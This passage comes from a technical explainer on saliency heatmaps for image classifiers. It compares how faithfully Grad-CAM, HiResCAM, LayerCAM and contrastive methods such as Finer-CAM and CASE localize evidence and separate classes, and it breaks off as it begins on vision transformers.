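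They then measured the distance between each heatmap and the true locations the network had used. For Grad-CAM, the mean distance ranged from 0.70 for potted plants to 2.80 for aeroplanes on the DenseNet variant, and from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes on the ResNet variant. For HiResCAM, it was 0 for every class by definition, because the true locations are defined as the terms of the score, which HiResCAM displays. The Grad-CAM distances confirm that its heatmaps deviate from the true locations on real images, and by more for some classes than for others, but they don't show whether a viewer would notice.

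Draelos and Carin ran a crowd study comparing Grad-CAM and HiResCAM heatmaps. They chose 250 image-class pairs at random and showed the two heatmaps for each pair side by side without naming the methods. For each pair, five Amazon Mechanical Turk workers said which heatmap was bigger, which was smoother or rounder, and which focused more on the object. In total, 42 workers made 3,750 judgements.

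Grad-CAM's heatmap looked bigger than HiResCAM's more often than the reverse for 16 of the 20 classes. For dogs, Grad-CAM's was judged bigger 71% of the time and HiResCAM's 14%, but for potted plants, HiResCAM's was judged bigger 68% of the time. Grad-CAM's heatmaps looked smoother or rounder more often for all 20 classes. They also seemed more focused on the object for 18 classes, and they overlapped slightly more with the annotated objects.

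On these networks, HiResCAM's map is exact at the level of grid cells, so where Grad-CAM covers more of the dog, it overstates how much of the dog the score depended on. The workers therefore preferred the less faithful heatmap on the third question, which is a problem for anyone who judges explanations by eye.

In medical images, the same error can make a model appear to have used the wrong organ. Draelos and Carin show two chest scans in which AxialNet detected lung abnormalities. HiResCAM highlighted the lungs, while Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall. A radiologist who saw only the Grad-CAM heatmaps might reject a model that had correctly used the lungs. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often this happens.

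Cai defends averaging on the grounds that gradients in deep networks can be noisy or close to zero, while the feature maps preserve the layout of the image more reliably. Averaging the gradients keeps more of the feature maps' content, but it may misrepresent what each cell contributed. The argument is reasonable for networks like VGG, but not for those with a single linear layer, where the gradients are the network's own weights and contain no noise.

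Cai compared both methods on VGG-16 with all 50,000 ImageNet validation images:

| Measure | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|
| Average drop when only the highlighted parts remain (lower is better) | 22.7% | 25.1% |
| Images whose probability rises when only these parts remain (higher is better) | 30.0% | 27.7% |
| Average drop when the highlighted parts are missing (higher is better) | 38.7% | 35.7% |
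| Amount of heat in the map (lower is better) | 30.1% | 27.9% |

Grad-CAM does best on the first three measures, but its heatmaps were also larger (last row), and larger heatmaps tend to do better on all three. Its lead therefore doesn't prove that its weights are better.

### A network that cannot see the bottom of the image

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested more directly whether Grad-CAM highlights regions a model does not use. Their network cannot use part of the image, so any heat in that part is an error, whether or not one accepts proofs or masking tests as evidence.

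The paper starts with a theorem about a small untrained network with one convolutional layer, max pooling and one linear layer. The linear layer's weights for the lower half of the grid are zero, so nothing there can affect the score. The filters and the other weights are random. If the network has more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value is positive at every location where the image isn't completely black, including in the lower half. The lower bound on this value rises with the number of filters and the brightness of the image patch.

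The proof works because the random channel weights are as likely to be positive as negative. In an unseen cell, the weighted sum of the feature maps is therefore equally likely to be positive or negative. The ReLU sets negative sums to zero and keeps positive ones, so the average is above zero. A given unseen cell lights up in about half of all such random networks, not in all of them.

The theorem is about networks before training. Taimeskhanov and colleagues point to research suggesting that some networks stay close to their initial state during training, and add that since ResNet, networks have most commonly ended in a single linear layer. But ResNet pools the feature maps before this layer and has no separate weights for each position, so it can't be made to ignore the lower half of the image in this way.

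For a realistic test, they trained a modified VGG-16 on ImageNet. They removed the pooling after the last convolution, which leaves a grid of 14 by 14 cells, and fixed the first fully connected layer's weights for the lower nine rows at zero, so only the top five rows can affect the score. Cells in these five rows also draw on pixels further down, so only the bottom 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows, or 24% of the image, have no influence at all. The network still ranked the right class first for 66.5% of the validation images, compared with 71.5% for the same design without the zeroed weights.

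Taimeskhanov and colleagues made two sets of 100 test images, covering the same 100 animal classes. Each image contains two animals of the same class, one of them largely in the unseen strip. For STACK-MIX, they joined the upper part of one ImageNet photograph to the bottom strip of another. This leaves an obvious seam, so for STACK-GEN they had the image generator DALL·E 3 produce pictures of one animal stacked on another and cropped them to fit.

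The table shows their measure of how much of each heatmap lies in the unseen strip, averaged over the images.

| Method | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8% | 22.8% |
| Score-CAM | 19.9% | 18.5% |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0% | 20.8% |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7% | 32.0% |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7% | 55.8% |
| HiResCAM | 0.0% | 0.0% |

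These percentages are easy to misread. They are ratios of norms, where the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared heatmap values $\Lambda$:

$$\mu = \frac{\lVert \Lambda_{\text{unseen}} \rVert}{\lVert \Lambda \rVert}$$

A uniform heatmap would score $\sqrt{54/224}$, or 49%, although only 24% of it lies in the strip. If all highlighted pixels were equally bright, Grad-CAM's 22% would mean that about 5% of them were in the strip. If the pixels in the strip were dimmer than the rest, that share would be larger. Eigen-CAM does worse than a uniform heatmap. It uses no information from the layers after the target layer, so it cannot account for the mask.

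The other methods fail because the convolutional layers still process the whole image. An animal in the strip activates the same feature maps as the one above it. The upper animal raises the class score, which gives those maps a high weight, and because the weight applies to the whole map, the heatmap highlights both animals. Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM calculate their weights without gradients, yet score almost the same as Grad-CAM. Their lead is small compared with the standard deviation of Grad-CAM's own score between images, which was 12 to 13 points. The error therefore comes from using a single weight per feature map, however a method calculates it. Grad-CAM also passes randomization tests, which check whether a heatmap changes when the network's weights do, so passing them doesn't rule out this error.

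HiResCAM assigns zero to the nine lower rows because the mask makes the gradient zero there. Its guarantee doesn't cover this network, which has three fully connected layers. The experiment therefore confirms that HiResCAM assigns zero to unused cells, but doesn't test whether it divides the evidence correctly among the cells the network uses.

The conditions were also chosen to provoke the error. Ordinary networks have no band of weights fixed at zero, and few photographs have a second animal of the same class in exactly the part of the image the network cannot use. The results show that a fairly accurate network can produce such heatmaps, but they don't measure how large the error is in an ordinary VGG.

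### Grid cells and pixels

HiResCAM makes a different error on the masked network. Its heatmap is always blank in the bottom 136 pixel rows, which are 61% of the image. These include the unseen strip, but also the 82 rows above it (37% of the image), which can influence the score through the receptive fields of the upper cells. If the network recognized an animal partly by legs in this band, the heatmap would place that evidence higher up. Grad-CAM can colour the band, but only because it spreads the same weight over the whole grid.

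This doesn't contradict the proof, which is about cells of the last feature maps. HiResCAM correctly shows that the later layers ignore the lower nine rows of cells. The error comes from stretching the grid over the photograph, a step that CAM's derivation doesn't cover either. *FAME* (2026) examined which pixels each cell depends on, using ResNet-101 and a photograph of a bear. Some cells responded to a small part such as the head or an ear, while others drew on much of the body and the surrounding background. Even when the contribution of one of these wider-ranging cells to the score is calculated exactly, the heatmap places it on a patch of the photograph that may account for only a fraction of that contribution.

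## Choice of layer and spatial resolution

A finer grid would locate the evidence more accurately when stretched over the photograph, and every convolutional network has finer grids in its earlier layers. Most users still choose the last convolutional layer because its feature maps carry the most information about the class. Early filters detect edges, which occur on dogs, fences and clouds alike.

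### What 49 numbers can show

On a 7 by 7 grid, each cell lies over a patch of 32 by 32 pixels, which is 2% of a 224 by 224 image. An object smaller than that can still make a cell bright, but the heatmap can't show its shape or where in the patch it lies. Even VGG's 14 by 14 grid is too coarse for some objects. When Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM maps as seeds for segmentation, one result missed the bicycles, possibly because their frames were too thin for the grid.

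Enlarging the grid hides how little it contains. Suppose one cell has a value of 1 and all the others 0. At a horizontal distance $x$ and a vertical distance $y$ from the centre of that cell's patch, both under 32 pixels, bilinear interpolation gives the value

$$\Big(1-\frac{x}{32}\Big)\Big(1-\frac{y}{32}\Big)$$

The result is a soft, roughly round spot, whether the network responded to a ball, a beak or a fence post. The spot covers about 630 pixels with a cut-off at 50% of the maximum, and about 1,960 with a cut-off at 20%. The interpolation formula determines both outlines, and edges in the photograph don't affect them.

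Resizing routines also differ in where they place the cell centres. Some keep the centres 32 pixels apart, with the outermost ones 16 pixels inside the image. Others put the outermost centres on the border, which moves heat near the edge by up to 16 pixels.

### One cell, many pixels

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls it "a huge leap of trust" to attribute a grid value to the pixels beneath it, but defends the step because convolutional networks roughly preserve the location of information. How closely they preserve it depends on the size of the receptive field.

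The theoretical receptive field includes every pixel that could affect the cell at all. Three layers of 3 by 3 filters give a field of 7 by 7 pixels, as *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (2021) explains, and the field is larger if the filters move in steps of more than one pixel. Each layer of 3 by 3 filters widens the field by two cells, and deeper in the network those cells are further apart. In the last stage of ResNet-50, three such layers work on cells 32 pixels apart, so they add 3 × 2 × 32 = 192 pixels. The same count for the whole network, in its original design, gives these widths:

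| Grid in ResNet-50 | Numbers in the heatmap | Patch under each cell | Theoretical receptive field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 by 56 | 3,136 | 4 by 4 pixels | 35 by 35 pixels |
| 28 by 28 | 784 | 8 by 8 | 99 by 99 |
| 14 by 14 | 196 | 16 by 16 | 291 by 291 |
| 7 by 7 | 49 | 32 by 32 | 483 by 483 |

At the last layer, the receptive field is more than twice as wide as the image, so each of the 49 cells could depend on every pixel. If all pixels in the field counted equally, we would have no reason to assign a cell's value to one patch of the image rather than another.

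The pixels in a cell's receptive field don't count equally. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, point out that a pixel in the middle of the field has many more routes through the layers to the cell than a pixel at the edge. Take three layers of filters that are 3 cells wide, with all weights equal to 1. In one dimension, the field's seven pixels have 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1 routes to the cell. In two dimensions, the centre pixel has 7 × 7 = 49 routes and a corner pixel has one.

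Luo and colleagues call the region with non-negligible influence the effective receptive field. (The terminology varies, and *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons* (2017) uses the same name for the whole area that could have an influence.) With many layers, the influence approaches a bell curve. For $n$ layers of equal-weight filters $k$ cells wide, its standard deviation is

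$$\sqrt{\frac{n(k^2-1)}{12}}$$

Going from 20 layers of 3 by 3 filters to 80 widens the theoretical field from 41 to 161 pixels, but the standard deviation only doubles, from 3.7 to 7.3 pixels. The effective field therefore covers a smaller share of the theoretical one as layers are added. Experiments with artificial networks roughly confirmed this. But the derivation assumes much simpler networks than ResNet-50, and Luo and colleagues also observed that the effective field can grow during training.

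The heatmap is blurred but in the right place if a cell's influence is a bell curve centred on its own patch, whereas a sideways shift in the effective field puts the heat in the wrong place. The experiments in *FAME* are relevant here because they use trained networks and real images. To find the pixels that influence one cell, the method changes the image in 500 small steps that push the cell's values towards zero, then records how much each pixel has changed and blurs the result.

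In the bear photograph, the grid cells depended on areas of very different sizes. The paper also shows a face in profile. In a shallow face-recognition network, each cell depended on a fairly fixed local area. In two deeper networks, cells in the top row depended on the middle of the face instead of the area they covered.

This is evidence of displacement as well as blur, but it consists of example pictures, without measurements of how far or how often the fields move. The blurring also widens each region, and when the researchers varied the number of steps, going beyond about 300 mainly added background. The examples show that a cell can depend on more than its own patch, but not that heatmaps of ordinary photographs are usually displaced.

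The same procedure can produce a heatmap for the class score directly in pixels, with no grid to enlarge. On 5,000 ImageNet photographs, these maps had an IoU of 46.1% with the annotated objects at a cut-off of 0.3, compared with 38.8% for Grad-CAM. Removing the top 10% of pixels in these maps also reduced the networks' performance more than removing the top 10% in Grad-CAM's maps, but at 50% Grad-CAM had a slightly larger effect. In a runtime test on faces, the procedure took about six times as long as Grad-CAM.

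### Grad-CAM at earlier layers

When Selvaraju and colleagues applied Grad-CAM at different depths of AlexNet and VGG-16 to a picture of a tiger cat, localization got progressively worse towards the input. This happened even though layers nearer the input have smaller patches and smaller receptive fields, which should place the heat closer to the pixels responsible. In a 200-layer ResNet, maps from neighbouring layers were mostly similar but differed more where the dimensions of the feature maps changed.

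"Grad-CAM: Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Gradient-based Localization" attributes the decline in heatmap quality at earlier layers to their small receptive fields, which limit them to local features. Grad-CAM adds to the problem by averaging the gradients across each feature map. Suppose an edge detector has a value of 1 on a dog's ear, 1 on a fence and 0 in the other two cells of a 2 by 2 grid. Let the gradient of the dog score be 0.8 at the ear, −0.6 at the fence and 0 elsewhere. The average is 0.05, so Grad-CAM colours the ear and the fence equally. Even in networks with global average pooling, the gradients within a feature map generally differ at these earlier layers.

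Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, in *LayerCAM*, set out to make earlier layers usable by giving each location its own weight. The weight is the gradient at that location if it is positive, and zero otherwise:

$$L^c_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \mathrm{ReLU}\big(g^k_{ij}\big)\,A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

In the example, LayerCAM gives the ear 0.8 and the fence 0. HiResCAM, which keeps negative gradients, would give the fence −0.6. The difference matters once several feature maps are summed. If another map adds 0.5 at the fence, HiResCAM's sum there is −0.1, which the ReLU sets to 0, but LayerCAM's sum is 0.5. LayerCAM can therefore highlight a place where the evidence against the class outweighs the evidence for it.

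LayerCAM's finer grid comes from earlier layers, whose maps Jiang and colleagues combine with those from deeper ones. Its separate weights don't add cells. At the last layer of ResNet-50, LayerCAM's map has 49 values, as Grad-CAM's does, and because of the pooling it is identical to the map from Grad-CAM+, the version of Grad-CAM without negative gradients. *Few-Shot Hyperspectral Aphid Detection via FastGAN Synthetic Data Generation, Transformer-Based Classification* (2026) nonetheless attributes LayerCAM's higher resolution, which matters for small or subtle features, to the separate weights.

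Cai and Abhayaratne compared the results with those of older methods. The single-cut-off ImageNet figures in their comparison come from earlier publications and are for VGG-16. The PASCAL VOC figures are for a network called ResNet-38 on the training images.

| Measure | CAM | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | LayerCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, class and box both correct | – | 43.6% | 45.4% | 47.2% |
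| The same, averaged over all cut-offs | – | 26.6% | 28.9% | 27.3% |
| PASCAL VOC, mean IoU at the best cut-off | 46.5% | 44.8% | 43.6% | 54.0% |
| The same, averaged over all cut-offs | 26.8% | 25.6% | 26.8% | 26.6% |

LayerCAM clearly leads at well-chosen cut-offs but loses that lead when results are averaged across cut-offs. Cai and Abhayaratne explain that combining the layers leaves only a few points with high values, so a high cut-off removes most of the object.

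The averages are a strict test, though, because they include cut-offs that nobody would choose. They also depend on how the values are spread. Taking the square root of every value would turn 0.25 into 0.5 without changing the pixels' ranking, so the average would change but the best achievable IoU would stay the same. LayerCAM seems to rank object pixels better than Grad-CAM, but someone who applies a fixed cut-off may not see the benefit.

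### Other routes to finer maps

Combining layers helps some networks more than others. On PASCAL VOC with ResNet-38, the first step of Region-CAM, which adds up positive gradients from several layers, raised the mean IoU from CAM's 46.5% to 54.1%. On ImageNet with VGG-16, the same step got 43.1% of images right, slightly fewer than Grad-CAM, so Region-CAM's lead over Grad-CAM in that test comes entirely from its later averaging within regions. Cai and Abhayaratne attribute the first step's weak result on VGG-16 to noise from the network's max pooling.

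Gradients in early layers are generally noisy. Relevance-CAM, one of the methods in the review by Eshghi and colleagues, replaces them with relevance scores passed back through the network by fixed rules. This makes the maps from early layers more stable, but also makes them depend on the choice of rules.

A larger input makes the grid finer without changing the target layer. ResNet-50 turns a 448-pixel image into a 14 by 14 grid, so each cell covers a quarter as much of the scene. The convolutional layers then require roughly four times as much computation. Every object also appears at twice the size, which may change the class score and the features the network responds to. The heatmap is computed from the score for the enlarged image, so one should check that the prediction is still the same. Enlarging the input doesn't work directly with VGG, whose fully connected layers expect a fixed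 number of cells.

Augmented Grad-CAM makes heatmaps for several transformed copies of the image and merges them into a finer one. The copies add information because the grid lines up with the scene differently in each. But the merged map describes the network's behaviour over a set of images, and the network may not respond to all of them in the same way.

The methods that produce the sharpest contours use components outside the classifier. F-CAM trains an additional decoder to draw full-resolution maps. Other methods use the segmentation model SAM, or spread the heat between positions that DINO, a network trained without labels, treats as similar. Eshghi and colleagues warn that such a map partly reflects what the other model has learned, and that authors should disclose the source of any outside information.

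The warning applies fully when SAM redraws a finished heatmap, but less to S2C, which uses SAM while training the classifier. That classifier may rely on more of the object, so a wide heatmap can be faithful to it, though not to a classifier trained without SAM. Researchers can check a redrawn heatmap directly by covering the image area that SAM added and seeing whether the class score falls.

### What to report with a heatmap

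These choices can change the heatmap even when the network stays the same, so readers need to know them. Eshghi and colleagues propose a short card for every evaluation that lists the model, target layer, explained output, normalization, cut-off, number of passes, outside models and metrics. The card should also list the grid size and the enlargement method. "Last convolutional layer" is too vague a description of the target layer, because the values before and after the final ReLU can give different maps. Showing the unsmoothed grid next to the enlarged map would also show which contours interpolation added.

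Normalizing each heatmap separately can make a negligible response look strong. Suppose a photograph contains a dog and no horse. The dog map has a maximum of 6, and the horse map has values between 0.01 and 0.03. If the software divides each map by its own maximum, both reach 1, and the horse map shows a spot as red as the one on the dog. If it divided both maps by 6, the horse map would reach only 0.005 and look blank.

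Scaling each map separately discards its original maximum, which can be useful. Selvaraju and colleagues used it in their pointing game to reject absent classes. That would not work after separate scaling, because every map with any positive value would have a maximum of 1. Printing the original maximum beside each map, or using one colour scale for all classes in an image, would preserve the information.

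Scaling each layer's map separately can cause a similar problem when a method combines layers. If the method sets each map's maximum to 1 before adding the maps, faint noise from an early layer can end up as bright as strong evidence from the last layer.

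## How well heatmaps separate one class from another

For a given image, the feature maps at the target layer are the same for every class. Heatmaps for "dog" and "cat" can therefore differ only because the feature maps get different channel weights (or, in HiResCAM and LayerCAM, different weights in each cell). Eigen-CAM doesn't use a class, so it produces only one heatmap per image. A dog and a cat in the same photograph probably activate different feature maps, which makes their heatmaps easy to tell apart. Heatmaps for two breeds of dog are harder to tell apart because the breeds activate mostly the same feature maps.

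The CAM toy example had weights of 1 and 0.5 for its two feature maps. Suppose a second class has weights of 0.9 and 0.6:

$$M_1 = \begin{pmatrix}4 & 0\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \quad M_2 = 0.9\cdot A^1 + 0.6\cdot A^2 = \begin{pmatrix}3.6 & 0\\ 1.2 & 1.2\end{pmatrix}$$

Both classes have a score of 1.5, so the network is undecided between them. After scaling, the top left cell has a brightness of 1 in both maps, and the lower cells have 0.25 in the first and 0.33 in the second. Few viewers would notice the difference, although both maps are exact. Subtracting the second from the first before scaling gives

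$$M_1 - M_2 = \begin{pmatrix}0.4 & 0\\ -0.2 & -0.2\end{pmatrix}$$

The top left cell favours the first class and the lower cells favour the second. The values add up to zero because the scores are equal. Each map mostly shows evidence that the two classes share, which hides the small part that separates them.

### Can people tell which class a map explains?

To test how well heatmaps separate one class from another, Selvaraju and colleagues used Guided Grad-CAM, which enlarges the Grad-CAM heatmap to the size of the photograph and multiplies it, pixel by pixel, by an image from guided backpropagation. Guided backpropagation follows the gradient of the class score back to the pixels but, at every ReLU, passes on only positive gradients at positions with positive activations. It brings out fine detail such as a cat's stripes, but the detail hardly depends on the class. For a photograph of a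 boxer dog and a tiger cat, Selvaraju and colleagues call the guided backpropagation images for the two classes indistinguishable. Nearly all the class information in Guided Grad-CAM therefore comes from the heatmap.

Selvaraju and colleagues chose PASCAL VOC 2007 photographs with exactly two labelled categories and made visualizations from VGG-16 and AlexNet. They asked 43 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers which of the two categories each visualization showed. The study used 90 image-category pairs, with four visualizations of each pair and nine answers per visualization. The workers chose correctly 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% of the time with guided backpropagation alone. With deconvolution, an older method that treats the ReLUs differently, they were right 53.33% of the time, and multiplying its visualizations by the Grad-CAM heatmap raised this to 61.23%. One of the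 two identical figures may be a mistake, since the researchers also say that Guided Grad-CAM did best.

Guessing would give 50%, so people scored below chance with guided backpropagation and only 11 points above it with Guided Grad-CAM. The study shows that the heatmap adds class information to a detailed image, but it didn't test the heatmap alone. The task was also fairly easy, because objects of two categories usually occupy different places in a photograph.

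A localization score can't replace such a study. When Selvaraju and colleagues computed Grad-CAM's own gradients with the guided backpropagation rule, the maps separated classes less well, but the localization error on ImageNet fell slightly, from 59.65% to 59.14%.

### Maps for the first and second guess

In *CASE*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) examined a harder situation by comparing, for each image, the heatmaps for the network's first and second choices of class. They calculated what share of the brightest 5% of pixels the two maps had in common. For each network and dataset, they sampled 1,000 validation images and kept those the network had classified correctly.

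The table shows the results of a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test for four networks trained on ImageNet. "Yes" means that the median overlap was significantly below 50%.

| Method | ConvNeXt-Large | DenseNet-201 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | No | Yes | No | No |
| Grad-CAM++ | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| LayerCAM | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Score-CAM | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
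| Ablation-CAM | No | Yes | No | No |
| CASE | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

CASE is Williamson and colleagues' own method. The five older methods failed in 10 of 20 combinations, and Grad-CAM passed only on DenseNet. Williamson and colleagues conclude that many widely used methods produce nearly identical explanations whatever the class. That conclusion is stronger than the test supports, because a map can fail when it shares only half of its brightest pixels with the other map. The test also compares only the brightest 5% of the image, which is about two and a half cells on a 7 by 7 grid, so differences elsewhere in the map don't count.

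The good results on DenseNet depend on the target layer. Williamson and colleagues first used the last convolutional layer. Each DenseNet layer adds a few feature maps to those from earlier layers, and this one contributes only 32 of the 1,920 that reach the classifier. Fewer than 20 of its channels were active on average, compared with several hundred in the other networks. They take this as a sign that DenseNet has compact, class-specific features, but a layer with 32 channels could not have had several hundred active. When they switched to the normalization layer that receives all 1,920 maps, only Score-CAM and CASE still passed.

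Correct heatmaps for two classes can overlap heavily, because the network's first two choices are often similar classes and the same part of the image may be the strongest evidence for both. In the toy example, the brightest cell is the same for both classes and both maps are exact. A low overlap doesn't show that a map is right. Two random selections of 5% of the pixels would share about 5% of them, so noise would pass easily. Grad-CAM++ passed on VGG-19, but the viewers in Fu and colleagues' experiment usually couldn't tell which class its VGG-16 maps explained.

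### Explaining the probability instead of the score

Grad-CAM normally explains the class score, but it can also explain the softmax probability, which brings in the competing classes. Differentiating the softmax formula gives

$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = P_c(1-P_c)\Big(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} - \sum_{d\neq c}\beta_d\,\frac{\partial S_d}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\Big), \qquad \beta_d = \frac{\exp(S_d)}{\sum_{m\neq c}\exp(S_m)}$$

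The gradient of the probability is thus the gradient of the class score minus a weighted average of the other classes' gradients. With scores of 5 for train, 3 for boat and 1 for horse, the train map subtracts 0.88 of the boat's gradient and 0.12 of the horse's. If the two classes in the toy example are the only ones, the other class gets all the weight, and the result is $M_1 - M_2$ up to a constant factor.

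Wang and Wang presented this approach in 2022 as a contrastive method. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) repeated experiments with it in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*. They trained VGG-16 on the CUB bird photographs and selected images for which the second most likely species had a probability above 10%. They then blurred everything except the regions with positive heatmap values for one species and compared the probabilities of the top two species.

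At first, the second species had on average 28.8% of the probability shared between the two. Keeping the regions from its ordinary Grad-CAM map raised this to 46.1%, and keeping those from the map of its probability raised it to 75.9%. For the first species, the share rose from 71.2% to 74.7% with the ordinary map and 85.8% with the probability map. Eriksson and colleagues say these results are expected because both the probability map and the measure are based on the probability. Still, the results show that an ordinary map for the second species contains a lot of evidence that also supports the first.

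The choice of map hardly mattered when the second species had a probability below 10%. The first species then kept 98.1% of the probability with the ordinary map and 97.9% with the other. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that the competing classes' gradients largely cancel when none of those classes stands out, and that the winning class's gradients tend to be larger anyway. The factor $P_c(1-P_c)$ also shrinks the whole map when the network is confident, to about a ten-thousandth at a probability of 0.9999, but this isn't visible once the map is scaled.

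### Choosing the class to compare with

*Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) describes Grad-CAM as answering "Why P?" and proposes explanations that answer "Why P, rather than Q?" When a heatmap is computed from the class probability, the network's scores determine Q, the class or classes that P is compared with. Finer-CAM and CASE select the comparison classes explicitly.

Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Finer-CAM*, start from a photograph of a blue grosbeak, a bird whose blue body resembles that of another species, the grandala. The Grad-CAM maps for the two species are almost identical because the blue body raises both scores. Zhang and colleagues trace this to the final layer's weights. Most pairs of classes have quite different weights, but nearly every class has a few others with very similar ones. Finer-CAM changes what the map explains:

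1. Choose the target class $c$ and three similar classes.
2. For each similar class $d$, compute the gradients of $S_c - \gamma S_d$, where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the comparison and is normally 0.6.
3. Average these gradients over each feature map. The resulting channel weight is $\alpha_k^c - \gamma\alpha_k^d$.
4. Average the channel weights over the three comparisons, add up the weighted feature maps and apply the ReLU.

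The method needs only the network's score for the grandala class, not a picture of one. With $\gamma = 1$ and the second class as the only comparison, the toy example gives $M_1 - M_2$, and the ReLU leaves only the top left cell. With the default $\gamma = 0.6$, the weights are 0.46 and 0.14. The lower cells keep a brightness of 0.15 although they favour the other class, so the default reduces shared evidence but doesn't remove all of it.

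The subtraction has to come before the ReLU and the scaling. If we subtract the two finished maps in the toy example, the top left cell becomes 1 − 1 = 0, and the only evidence for the first class disappears. Zhang and colleagues found that subtracting finished maps gave noisy results.

CASE uses the network's mistakes to choose the comparison classes and calculates how much to subtract:

1. Find the three classes that the network most often confuses with the target class on validation images.
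2. Compute the gradient of the target score, $g$, and the average gradient of the three other scores, $\bar g$.
3. Remove the part of $g$ that points in the same direction as $\bar g$:

$$g_\perp = g - \frac{\langle g, \bar g\rangle}{\lVert \bar g\rVert^2}\,\bar g$$

4. Multiply the feature maps by $g_\perp$, add them up, apply the ReLU and enlarge the result.

In the toy example, with the second class as the only comparison, the fraction in step 3 is 1.2 / 1.17, or 1.03. So CASE subtracts slightly more than the whole second map, which leaves 0.31 in the top left cell and −0.23 in the lower ones. The signs are reversed for the second class, and after the ReLU the two maps highlight no cell in common. This makes CASE's success in the overlap test less impressive, because the network's second choice is likely to be one of the classes it often confuses with the first.

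If the two gradients are almost parallel, the subtraction leaves very little, and scaling makes that remainder look as strong as any other evidence. Williamson and colleagues checked 4,774 maps and found no remainder smaller than a ten-thousandth of the original gradient, so none of the maps were empty. But a remainder of 1% of the original gradient would pass this check and still be shown at full brightness.

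### Results of the contrastive methods

Zhang and colleagues trained classifiers on top of CLIP's image encoder and masked the 5% of pixels with the highest heatmap values. Their main measure, the relative drop, is how much the target class's probability falls minus how much the most similar class's probability falls. The table shows each method alone and with Finer-CAM's comparison added. Birds-525 covers 525 bird species.

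| Method | Relative drop, Birds-525 | Relative drop, CUB | Heat inside the bird's box, CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.174 → 0.192 | 0.101 → 0.112 | 58.2% → 62.9% |
| LayerCAM | 0.186 → 0.201 | 0.106 → 0.110 | 62.5% → 68.2% |
| Score-CAM | 0.151 → 0.163 | 0.090 → 0.098 | 67.0% → 68.3% |

Finer-CAM's gains in relative drop are consistent but small, at most 1.8 percentage points here, and the method optimizes something close to this measure. Comparing with only the second most likely class gave the best result on Birds-525, 0.198, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this optimizes the measure directly. Comparing with the fourth most likely class gave 0.174, no better than plain Grad-CAM. The ordinary deletion test, which tracks only the target class, showed almost no difference.

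Williamson and colleagues also masked the top 5% of pixels but measured only the fall in the predicted class's probability. On ResNet-50, it fell by 14.1 percentage points with CASE and 13.6 with Grad-CAM, not a significant difference. On VGG-19, the fall was significantly smaller with CASE (13.2 points) than with LayerCAM (15.4) or Score-CAM (14.7). Williamson and colleagues explain that removing evidence shared by several classes can lower the probability more than removing evidence unique to one.

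### What a contrastive map leaves out

A contrastive map no longer shows what produced the class score. The bird's blue body may contribute more to the grosbeak score than anything else in the picture, but it fades from the map because it contributes about as much to the grandala score. A blank area can therefore mean that the network didn't use that area, or that the area contributed about equally to both classes.

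The heatmap also changes with the reference class. For one bird with a yellow neck and chest, Grad-CAM highlighted those parts, while comparisons with three similar species highlighted the wing, the head and the back. Readers need to know the reference class and the value of $\gamma$ to interpret such a map. Eshghi and colleagues regard the choice of reference class as the remaining challenge for Finer-CAM, which works best when that class looks very similar to the target class. Zhang and colleagues report that Finer-CAM may produce just the ordinary map for a class unlike any other, and that it often doesn't help when the classifier is wrong.

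Zhang and colleagues list as one advantage that the method suppresses shared backgrounds, such as a beach behind a bird. This can make it harder to detect a Clever Hans predictor, a model that gets right answers by relying on an irrelevant cue. If a network recognizes both trains and trams by their rails, the ordinary map for "train" shows the rails, but a map of "train rather than tram" may leave them blank.

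## Heatmaps for vision transformers

A vision transformer has no convolutional feature maps, but Grad-CAM can use the values the network computes for each image patch in their place, though this doesn't work at every layer. Several newer methods start from the network's attention weights instead.

### Patches, tokens and attention

ViT-Base, a common vision transformer, cuts a 224 × 224 pixel image into a 14 × 14 grid of 196 patches, each 16 × 16 pixels. A linear layer turns each patch into a token, a list of 768 numbers, and the network then adds information about the patch's position. The network also has a class token, which doesn't correspond to any patch and gathers information from the whole image.

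The tokens then pass through 12 blocks. Each block begins with self-attention, which mixes information between tokens. The network computes a query, a key and a value from every token, each a shorter list of numbers. It compares the query of token $i$ with the keys of all tokens, and a softmax turns the results into attention weights $A_{ij}$ that add up to 1. The output for token $i$ is the average of all the values $v_j$ with these weights:

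$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}}\Big), \qquad o_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,v_j$$

Here $Q$ and $K$ hold the queries and keys, and $d_h$ is the length of a query. Each block of ViT-Base does this in 12 parallel heads, each with its own attention weights. The block adds the heads' combined result to the original token (a residual connection) and then processes each token separately in a small network. After the last block, the classifier computes the class scores from the class token alone.

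### Grad-CAM on tokens

To run Grad-CAM, one treats each of the 768 positions in a token as a channel. The $k$-th numbers of the 196 patch tokens, arranged in the order of the patches, form a 14 by 14 feature map. With $z_{i,k}$ for the $k$-th number of patch token $i$ and $N$ for the number of patches, the formulas are the familiar ones:

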